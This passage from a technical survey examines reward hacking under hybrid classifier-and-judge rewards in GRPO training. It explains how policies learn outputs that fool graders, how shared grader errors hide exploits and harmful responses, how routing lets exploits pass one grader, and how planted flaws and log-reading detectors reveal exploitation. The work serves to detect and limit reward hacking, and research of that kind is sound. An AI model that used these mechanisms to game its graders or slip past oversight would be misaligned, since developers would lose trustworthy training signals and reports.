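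The policy could also learn to write answers that the classifier overrates with high confidence, which the router never sends to the judge. The study did not measure whether this happened. It reports the total number of judge calls in each run but not how the share of pairs sent to the judge changed over time, and it did not have the judge check a sample of the pairs scored by the classifier alone. The runs also lasted only 76 batches, and in several of the experiments described earlier, policies did not begin to exploit their graders until after hundreds of steps.

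### Judging after a filter

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same reward, so developers can skip the judge for such groups. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, tried this with a version of GRPO called BD-GRPO, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify long documents and explain its decisions. One task was to predict from a patient's discharge summary whether they would be readmitted to hospital. A correct label earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

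Before this training, 72% to 81% of groups of eight answers were entirely right or entirely wrong, depending on the dataset. BD-GRPO therefore samples answers to six times as many prompts as it needs, discards the groups whose rewards are all equal, and trains on 16 of the remaining groups. In one variant, GPT-4o-mini then rated how faithful each explanation was to the document. The system normalised these ratings separately and added them with a weight of 0.2.

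With 16 groups of eight answers per step and 260 steps, a run needed 33,280 judge calls. Zhou and colleagues say that judging after the filter halves the cost, but their settings suggest the saving could be larger, because rating all the sampled answers would take about 200,000 calls. The filter also works better in this order. If the ratings were added first, small differences between them would make almost every group look informative, including groups in which every label was wrong.

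The judge improved the explanations but did not clearly improve the classifications. A separate judge's ratings of the explanations rose from 3.44 to 3.72 out of 5 on peer-review data, but only from 4.31 to 4.33 on the hospital data. Zhou and colleagues left the judge out of their standard method.

Their filter relied on correct labels. If a learned classifier replaced those labels, the judge would miss some exploits. Suppose a pass-fail classifier accepts all eight answers in a group because they all contain the same exploit. The filter discards the group before the judge grades it, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit. A classifier with continuous scores causes the opposite problem. Its scores are almost never exactly equal, so the filter removes almost nothing, and a developer would need to set a minimum spread for keeping a group.

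### Replacing the judge during training

Lyngkhoi and colleagues, who designed the AgentTune library, recommend using the LLM judge mainly for evaluation. They argue that calling it on every answer during GRPO adds a lot of delay for a small improvement in the signal. For training, the library offers a "distilled judge", a compact text classifier that scores the prompt and answer in the judge's place. They present this as a design choice, not the result of a comparison.

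Such a classifier could save many judge calls. Labelling 20,000 answers to train it takes about as many calls as ten steps of Bhattarai and colleagues' run. After that, GRPO training needs no judge calls, and the judge can grade a small sample as a reference.

However, the policy then trains against only a fixed classifier, whose false-positive rate may rise during training, as it did with the Lean evaluators. Periodic checks by the judge could reveal this increase, but not the mistakes the classifier learned from the judge.

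### When a judge call fails

Any system that calls a judge thousands of times needs a rule for calls that return no usable score. Bhattarai and colleagues require the judge to return its scores in a fixed format and give the answer a reward of 0 if a program can't read them. This stops the policy from gaining reward when an answer causes the judge to fail, but it can give a good answer a strongly negative advantage. If long answers or answers containing code cause more failures, the policy will learn to avoid writing such answers.

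Falling back on the classifier's score when the judge's output is unreadable would be riskier in a hybrid reward, because a policy could avoid the judge's score by writing answers that cause this. It is safer to repeat the call and leave the answer out of the update if the call fails again, provided that failures are rare.

A complete outage needs a different response. If the judge's server goes down and every answer gets a judge score of 0, a policy rewarded with a weighted sum trains on the classifier alone, as it does when the judge rejects a whole group. The program raises no error. AgentTune stops the run when a reward function fails outright instead of recording a 0.

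### Routing requires only one approval

Routing saves judge calls by having only one grader score each answer, so an exploit only has to get past that grader. Suppose the classifier accepts a certain exploit 90% of the time, the judge accepts it 10% of the time, and the router sends a random 20% of such answers to the judge. The exploit then passes 74% of the time. A gate that requires both graders to approve would let it pass only 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but it would also wrongly reject more good answers than routing does.

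In pairwise routing, the classifier may score some of an answer's comparisons and the judge others. The answer's advantage is an average of these comparisons, so a win with one grader can offset a loss with the other. If the classifier prefers an exploit to two rivals by 1.5 each and the judge prefers the third rival, the exploit's advantage is still +0.33, so the update makes the exploit more likely.

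## Errors that the classifier and the judge share

The case for a hybrid reward rests on four premises:

- The classifier and the judge make their mistakes on different outputs.
- The combination rule rewards an output only if both graders approve it.
- The judge sees the output.
- Training does not find the outputs that fool both graders.

The last premise is needed because real graders sometimes overrate the same output, so it matters how training treats those outputs. A weighted sum can reward an output that only one grader approves, and routing lets the classifier approve outputs that are never sent to the judge. A developer can avoid both problems by choosing a stricter rule and paying for more judge calls, but this does not change which errors the graders share.

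### What correlated errors cost

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the classifier accepts 20% of bad answers and the judge accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both accept 2%. More generally, let $a$ and $b$ be the two false-positive rates and $r$ the correlation between the graders' false acceptances. The share of bad answers that both accept is

$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

If the classifier's and the judge's errors were independent, a gate would let through 2% of bad answers. A correlation of 0.4 raises that to 6.8%, more than triple, though the gate would still block most bad answers.

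Correlations of this size are common among LLM judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judges the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r},$$

which gives 2.18 for this panel. By the same formula, two graders with a correlation of 0.4 are worth about 1.4. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten open-weight judges at 3.5, and found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

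Using more capable models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but another model may share a larger fraction of them.

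Developers can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement between the graders. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) models each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If the two graders' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the error of the average score has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. The expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance of the two scores from their average, is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/2$. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.8, the disagreement falls from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $0.1\sigma^2$, but the average score becomes less reliable because its error variance rises from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $0.9\sigma^2$.

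Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't identify a shared error. If both graders give an answer a score of 0.9, the scores look the same whether the answer deserves 0.9 or 0.4. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

### Whether judges repeat a classifier's mistakes

A classifier and an LLM judge work more differently than two LLM judges do, so their errors might overlap less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests this on 5,003 judgments with human labels. It compares three inexpensive LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two models that take written instructions, as a judge does, but return only a probability for each permitted answer, as a classifier does. These two models are Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, and Decider, an open-weight model from Perplexity.

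Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors on which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all. The three judges gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges' errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 50.3%. This baseline is high because it accounts for each judge's general habits, using the rate at which the judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's wrong answers, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's wrong answers and 79.8% of the Decider's.

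The Decider and the judges may share some errors because of how the Decider was trained. The Decider's released code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples, and one of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, is from the same family. A classifier trained on a judge's verdicts could also learn the judge's errors.

The shared errors limited what the judges could add. Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to simulate a cascade that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of the three inexpensive judges. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points.

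The 96.0% figure includes errors in both directions, so it is not the chance that a judge would approve an exploit. On six of the seven sets, Jev and the LLM judges gave lower ratings on average than people did. When both graders underrate a good answer, the policy receives too little reward, which gives it nothing to exploit. The human labels were also uncertain. Among the items with confident errors, 72 had ratings from several people, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those.

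*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra. On JudgeBench, which asks for the better of two answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, Jev alone was 12 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6. A cascade that sent GPT-6 the 65% of pairs on which Jev was least confident closed 94% of that gap. Jev or GPT-6 disagreed with the benchmark's label on 69 items. Human reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of these and with Jev on one.

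A strong judge can work out the answers in JudgeBench, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used ratings of essays and conversations, which leave less to work out. The cascade also kept Jev's confident verdicts, so its result doesn't show whether GPT-6 would have corrected them. Li and colleagues found that on the 3,744 items across several benchmarks where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was right on 94.7% and GPT-6 on 94.4%. Replacing Jev's verdicts on those items would therefore gain nothing on average, and the judge helped mainly where Jev was unsure.

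Jev's confidence was also less useful for detecting its errors when the wrong answer had a more elaborate style than the right one. For such pairs, the probability that an error had lower confidence than a correct verdict was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for pairs in matching styles. A policy rewarded by Jev might learn to write in a more elaborate style.

### Jev as a reward for safety

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev during GRPO training that taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to avoid helping with harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training set, and the rest were general instructions and harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

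Jev estimated the probability $p$ that a response would meaningfully help cause harm. Its confidence was the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as confident if this value was at least 0.93, the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 calibration items were right. A confident miss is therefore a harmful response that Jev passed as safe with $p$ at 0.07 or less.

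They compared five main rewards for responses to harmful prompts:

- **Probability:** the reward is $1-p$.
- **Binary:** the reward is 1 if $p$ is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- **Delegation:** the reward is $1-p$ when Jev is confident. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini decides whether the response is harmful, and the reward is 0 or 1.
- **Judge alone:** GPT-4o mini decides for every response.
- **Probability with helpfulness:** the reward is $1-p$, and responses to the other prompts also earn a reward for helpfulness.

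On the harmless and general prompts, Jev also scored whether the policy had refused, and every condition rewarded the policy for not refusing. Each condition had two runs per policy, but the binary reward was tested only on Llama.

Two reference graders measured the remaining harm. The main one was Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, and the other was gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues used their labels to calculate two quantities:

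$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all harmful responses}}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses to harmful prompts}}.$$

The amount of confident misses, as a percentage of all responses, equals the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed multiplied by the percentage of responses that are harmful. The share and the amount can therefore move in opposite directions. In the first Llama run with the probability reward, harmful responses fell from 10.3% of all responses in the first 50 steps to 3.0% in the second half of training. The share that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, but the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The share rose because confident misses fell by 64% while other harmful responses fell by 72%.

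The share may therefore rise only because training removes other harm faster, even if the policy isn't learning to exploit the classifier's confident errors. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration" and use "escape" only for a significant increase in the amount.

The table shows the results for Llama, with the two runs separated by a slash. The passed harm column shows how much passed harm changed from the first 50 steps to the second half of training. The other columns give percentages after the last step: harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded, harmless but suspicious-looking OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the policy refused, and AlpacaEval comparisons that the policy won against the starting model.

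| Reward | Amount of passed harm (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50.0 |
| Probability | 1.48 → 0.54 / 1.74 → 1.30 | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Binary | 2.41 → 3.93 / 2.00 → 3.74 | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Delegation | 1.58 → 2.59 / 1.65 → 2.27 | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
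| Judge alone | 1.67 → 2.71 / 2.17 → 2.60 | 6.0 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 31.5 | 25.3 / 33.1 |
| Probability with helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47 / 1.43 → 0.47 | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |

The amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the decrease was statistically significant in seven. These runs include both policies, the helpfulness condition and three Llama runs with other training settings. Measured with gpt-oss-120b, the amount fell in 10 of the 11. This is good evidence that training doesn't always push a policy toward a classifier's confident errors, at least within 300 steps.

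Errors that the classifier and the judge share may do unusually little harm in safety training. A plain refusal already earns nearly the full reward on a harmful prompt, so a harmful response that Jev mistakes for a safe one has little or no advantage over it. On a hard mathematics problem, an honest attempt usually fails, so an accepted exploit has a large advantage.

The probability reward made ordinary answers worse. Every Llama checkpoint trained with it lost to the starting model on AlpacaEval. The helpfulness reward reversed this on Llama but not on Qwen, where the trained policy won 44.1% and 46.5% of comparisons.

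### What the added graders caught

Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, a set with human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of them but never confidently flagged a harmless response, so all its confident errors were ones a policy could exploit. A later version of Jev confidently passed 29 harmful responses.

The thresholds of two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, were set so that each was uncertain about the same proportion of responses as Jev. Of the 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently missed 30 and Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29. Fifteen of these (5.6% of the 267) would get past a check that used both, compared with about three (1.2%) if their errors were independent. WildGuard shared 16 of Jev's misses.

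Both of these are classifiers, so they provide little evidence about an LLM judge. For a comparison with an LLM judge, two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. GPT-4o mini then graded all 200, including those that Jev was confident about, which delegation would never have sent to it.

Where Jev was uncertain, GPT-4o mini, the judge, caught seven of the nine harmful responses but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones in that group. It caught none of the ten harmful responses that Jev confidently missed. Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one of those ten and missed the other nine.

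So in this sample, a judge that saw every output would have caught almost none of the confident misses. Sending most of them to the judge would also require many judge calls. On WildGuardTest, raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 reduced Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but would have sent 63% of all responses to the judge.

Adding the judge during training made the policy more cautious without clearly making it safer. With delegation, Llama refused 49.7% and 39.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% with the probability reward. The judge's many false alarms on uncertain responses could explain the increase. Harmful requests succeeded slightly less often with delegation, but the confidence intervals overlapped with those for the probability reward. On Qwen, harmful requests succeeded 23.7% of the time after one delegation run, almost the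 same as the starting model's 24.0%. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is old and weak, and a stronger one might have done better on the uncertain responses. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the nine harmful ones and only 25.8% of the harmless ones.

The audit is too small to estimate reliably how often judges miss what Jev misses. A judge that caught a quarter of all confident misses would still catch none out of ten about 6% of the time. The labels are also uncertain. The two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21, and none of the ten confident misses was labeled harmful by both. When they disagreed, the final label followed one annotator. Some of these responses may therefore be borderline cases that a judge could pass without being clearly wrong.

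The same uncertainty affects the measurements made during training. Of 60 responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label. Lee and colleagues estimate that their reference graders overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. The measured direction of change could still be right if this factor stayed constant during training, but that is unconfirmed because the audit covered only the end of training.

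A reference grader can also share the reward classifier's errors. In two other Llama runs, WildGuard replaced Jev as the reward. Passed harm hardly changed according to Qwen3Guard, but according to gpt-oss-120b it rose in both runs, and in one it rose significantly, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of the 310 late responses behind this rise as unsafe. Nobody labelled them by hand, so it is unclear which reference grader was right.

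### Binary and graded rewards

The binary reward used the same classifier as the probability reward, but with the binary reward the amount of passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. These were the only significant increases that Qwen3Guard measured across all its responses. The final HarmBench results would not have revealed the problem, because the policy still complied with far fewer harmful requests than the starting model.

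One reason may be that a binary reward discards most of the information in Jev's probabilities. Suppose Jev gives one response in a group a 6% probability of being harmful and the other seven 1%. The binary reward is 1 for all eight, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The probability reward is 0.94 for the first response and 0.99 for the rest, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies this small difference, giving the first response a strongly negative advantage. If Jev's small differences reflect real differences in harm, this keeps discouraging subtle harm after every response has passed the threshold, but it hurts training when the differences are only noise.

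The frequency of identical rewards fits this explanation. On Llama, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of harmful-prompt groups with the binary reward and in 70% to 75% with the probability reward. The judge, which also returned only 0 or 1, left 87% to 88% of groups without a learning signal. Lee and colleagues add that the binary signal was larger when it occurred, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 0.06. But they configured GRPO to divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the larger spread should not have produced larger advantages.

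The increase in passed harm may also be limited to certain topics. When measured with Qwen3Guard, it was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, but measurements with gpt-oss-120b showed no significant change on those prompts. Lee and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also supports using a binary reward. It trained a model to avoid false claims by checking its output against retrieved documents. The reward was 0 if the documents contradicted anything in the output and 1 otherwise. The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when the reward was a continuous factuality score. The paper attributes the difference partly to the continuous score's sensitivity to style.

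The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rounding a score to 0 or 1 helps if small differences in the score mostly reflect style, because it removes the reward for improving style further, but it hurts if they reflect the quality the developer wants. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly advises that a continuous reward is safer the closer the measured quantity is to the real goal.

The threshold also matters. The factuality reward gave no reward to an output with a single contradiction, whereas the binary Jev reward gave the full reward to a response with a 49% probability of being harmful. Lee and colleagues did not test a stricter threshold or a reward with a few intermediate levels. A stricter threshold might have discouraged more harm, but it would still have given every response below it the same reward.

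### Training against several graders at once

Lee and colleagues did not train a policy against a classifier and a judge that both had to approve every response. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) comes closer to this setup, although all its graders were language models. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics with a variant of GRPO. Each grader read the solution without seeing the correct answer and estimated the probability that the answer to "Is the answer correct?" was "Yes".

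The policy first served as its own grader. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained on the correct answers. When training continued far beyond that point, the solutions became formulaic assertions that the answer was right, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

Rentschler and Roberts then added three frozen graders from other model families: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of the logarithms of the four probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order as the product of those probabilities. This makes it hard for an answer to earn a high reward by exploiting the errors of only some of the graders. An answer that gets 99% from three graders and 1% from the fourth ranks below one that gets 70% from all four, whereas a plain average of the probabilities would rank the first answer higher.

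The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found formulaic wrong solutions that most of the graders marked correct. Using graders from four families and a strict rule did not stop the policy from exploiting errors the graders shared. However, all four graders were small models that answered without reasoning first, and one was the policy itself, so a strong judge might have rejected these solutions.

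Showing the grader the correct answer for 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse. This agrees with Afrin and Shihab's result that only an outside measure of quality can expose a shared error. On a task with no exact checker, that measure would have to come from people or another source that the developer trusts.

Combining graders can still reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced it but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In the Lean experiments described earlier, the cascade of two models also held up better than a single classifier.

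The classifier and the judge may also share more errors as the policy improves, because a more capable model makes more convincing mistakes. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o mini checked Qwen2.5 models' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from the model with 14 billion. These were separate models rather than one policy at different stages of training, but the comparison suggests that a judge's false-positive rate on the starting policy's answers could understate the rate later in training, when the policy is better.

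Stronger judges accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected correct ones. On hard mathematics problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues also show how a shared error can stay hidden during training. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini checked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, and a stronger model's answers replaced the ones it rejected. The smaller model then trained on these replacements. In every round, GPT-4o mini estimated that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Most of the wrong answers that reached users were ones that GPT-4o mini had already accepted, so it accepted them again when asked to estimate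 the error rate. This was a single run with ordinary fine-tuning, not GRPO, and the model became worse.

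## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

A hybrid reward can rise while the policy gets worse. If the classifier's average score rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and the judge's falls from 0.8 to 0.5, their average rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Plotting the two scores separately reveals this problem. But if the policy learns to produce answers that both graders overrate, both curves rise, and only a reference grader can reveal the problem.

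The plots should show raw scores, because decoupled normalisation makes each grader's scores average zero in every group, however the policy changes. If the reward uses a gate, it helps to plot the share of answers that pass and the average classifier score of those answers.

### Measurements outside the reward

A stronger judge from another model family can serve as the reference grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to mark each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to benchmark questions outside the training set. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it is too expensive to grade every training answer but affordable for periodic checks.

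For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, Sonnet's and GPT-4o-mini's scores both rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. Sonnet's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600.

The opposite directions of the two curves matter more than the size of the gap. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount lowers the whole curve but can't make it fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change with the policy's style could, so someone should also read the answers. In this case, the late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a scientific question reached the length limit. A second reference grader is also useful, since the two that Lee and colleagues used in the Jev experiments sometimes gave conflicting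 results on whether harm had risen.

Exact checks on part of the data avoid the errors that judges share. Lyu and colleagues ran a rule-based checker on 100 problems every ten steps. It agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses. The other five were correct answers that the checker rejected because they lacked the required box, so a policy that only stopped using the box would seem to get worse. When no checker covers a whole task, part of the task may still be checkable. In the refund example, searching the payment records would reveal replies that promise a refund nobody has issued.

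Human reviewers should concentrate on outputs that both graders approve, because training reinforces these outputs and checking for disagreement between the graders won't flag them. If reviewers find no bad answers in a random sample of 100 of these outputs, up to about 3% of them could still be bad, at 95% confidence. If they find none in a sample of 300, that limit falls to about 1%.

### Planting a known flaw in the judge

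It is hard to test any of these measurements on an ordinary judge, because nobody knows all its flaws or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with a flaw they chose. One judge gives an answer a score $J$ based on a rubric. A second judge looks for a particular feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The policy's reward is

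$$R = J + 0.5\,b.$$

The four features were certain words, a warm or polite closing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to follow instructions and to answer medical questions, with one feature per run. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The policy learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it did not learn to add warm or polite closings in the instruction task or the fixed structure in the medical task, possibly because it rarely wrote them in those tasks.

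They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two measures both passed their thresholds: the average gap between $R$ and $J$, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. By the formula for $R$, the average gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of answers earn it. The date therefore marks when the feature became common rather than when quality began to fall.

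The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer (with $J$ above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in a worse one. The last column shows estimates from RHDA, a detector that had no access to the true dates.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (range) | RHDA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
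| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

Exploitation tended to start earlier when good answers already contained the feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also makes such a feature more common, so the policy earns the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how often the policy wrote each feature at the start.

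Exploitation could spread quickly once it started. In the medical run that rewarded certain words, the share of top-scoring answers with this feature rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. A developer who checked every 100 steps could have missed the whole transition. The fixed structure spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Qwen3-4B was also less reliable at writing it when asked, succeeding in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

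Whether a developer notices an exploit also depends on the benchmark. The policy that learned self-praise in the instruction task scored 23.7% on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the planted flaw. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares general answers, it scored 10.5 compared with 8.5 for the other policy, so a developer who used only Arena-Hard would have picked it.

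### Finding the start from training logs

RHDA (Reward Hacking Detection Agent) is a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It can see the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not $J$ and $b$ separately. It compares early and late answers to look for a shortcut that has become more common, then counts how often the shortcut appears at several checkpoints to narrow down the training step where the increase began.

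Using Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for a general coding agent running the same model. RHDA's largest error, 82 steps, was for the fixed structure, which spread so gradually that the estimate still fell within the range of plausible steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged 16 checkpoints one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. RHDA cost about five cents per run in API fees.

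The test included only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it cannot measure the false-alarm rate. RHDA's tools also look for known kinds of shortcut, and the planted features are easy to spot in text. A reply that falsely promises a refund looks just like an honest one, so a detector that uses only the logs would have no clear sign to count.

RHDA was better at identifying when an exploit began than what it was. In the medical run that rewarded certain words, it reported that answers were getting longer, although its evidence included the rewarded phrase "feel free". A person should therefore read the evidence before changing the reward. People can rate a shortcut reliably once they know what to look for. Five of the researchers independently rated how strongly 120 answers showed a named feature, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897. In the Jev experiments, two annotators judging whether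 responses were harmful agreed far less.

### Removing rubric criteria at random

If the rubric stays the same at every step, the policy can learn to exploit it. For example, a tidy summary at the top of each answer may satisfy the criterion "well organised" on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Yang and colleagues therefore remove a random share $f$ of the criteria at each step and compute the reward from the others. They score all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

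Randomly dropping rubric criteria can weaken an exploit under GRPO. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one answer in a group of eight meets one more criterion than the other seven, which have equal scores. Its advantage, after division by the group's standard deviation, is +2.65. If each step removes five criteria at random, that lead disappears half the time, so the average advantage falls to 1.32. An answer that meets five more criteria than the others loses its whole lead in only one of the 252 possible draws, so its average advantage stays at 2.64. Yang and colleagues analyse the advantage before division by the standard deviation. In that case, dropout shrinks all average advantages by the same factor and adds the most noise to those that depend on one criterion. They present this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

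The table shows Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600, as a percentage.

| Policy | Questions | No dropout | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Scientific | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Scientific | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Scientific | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

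For the 8B policy, removing half the criteria also reduced the share that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5% on scientific questions and from 40.4% to 37.2% on medical ones. The method needs no extra judge calls, and the score on the full training rubrics changed by less than one point. Removing 60% of the criteria was too much and lowered Sonnet's medical score to 27.7%.

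Most of these figures come from single runs, and scores can vary between runs. In the one repeated setting, the 4B policy with half the criteria removed scored 26.2% on medical questions in one run and 23.1% in another. The lower score is slightly below that of the run without dropout. The 8B policy's gains of 6 to 7 points on scientific questions are less likely to be due to chance.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria removed, the 8B policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak on scientific questions. Its best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Stopping training when the reference grader's score peaked would therefore have helped more than dropout, although a developer can do both.

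Rubrics sometimes contain several versions of the same requirement. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 75% of the time. Removing them together lowers this to 50%. In the paper's six main comparisons, removing similar criteria together raised Sonnet's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. But in an earlier pair of runs with the 4B policy on medical questions, it lowered the score by 1.1 points.

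In a hybrid reward, randomly removing criteria would protect only the judge's rubric, because a classifier that returns one number has no criteria to remove. Randomly removing a whole grader would be a mistake, because an exploit would have to work on only the remaining grader during those training steps.

### Gradient regularisation and the KL penalty

A KL penalty restrains good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising steepness instead. They argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy changes the score a lot. A wrong answer might, for example, fool a judge only with one exact kind of formatting. Their method maximises

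$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $J(\phi)$ is now the average reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, the gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how steeply that reward changes with the parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

At each step, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. It uses the difference between the two gradients to move the parameters toward a flatter region. In one set-up, this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

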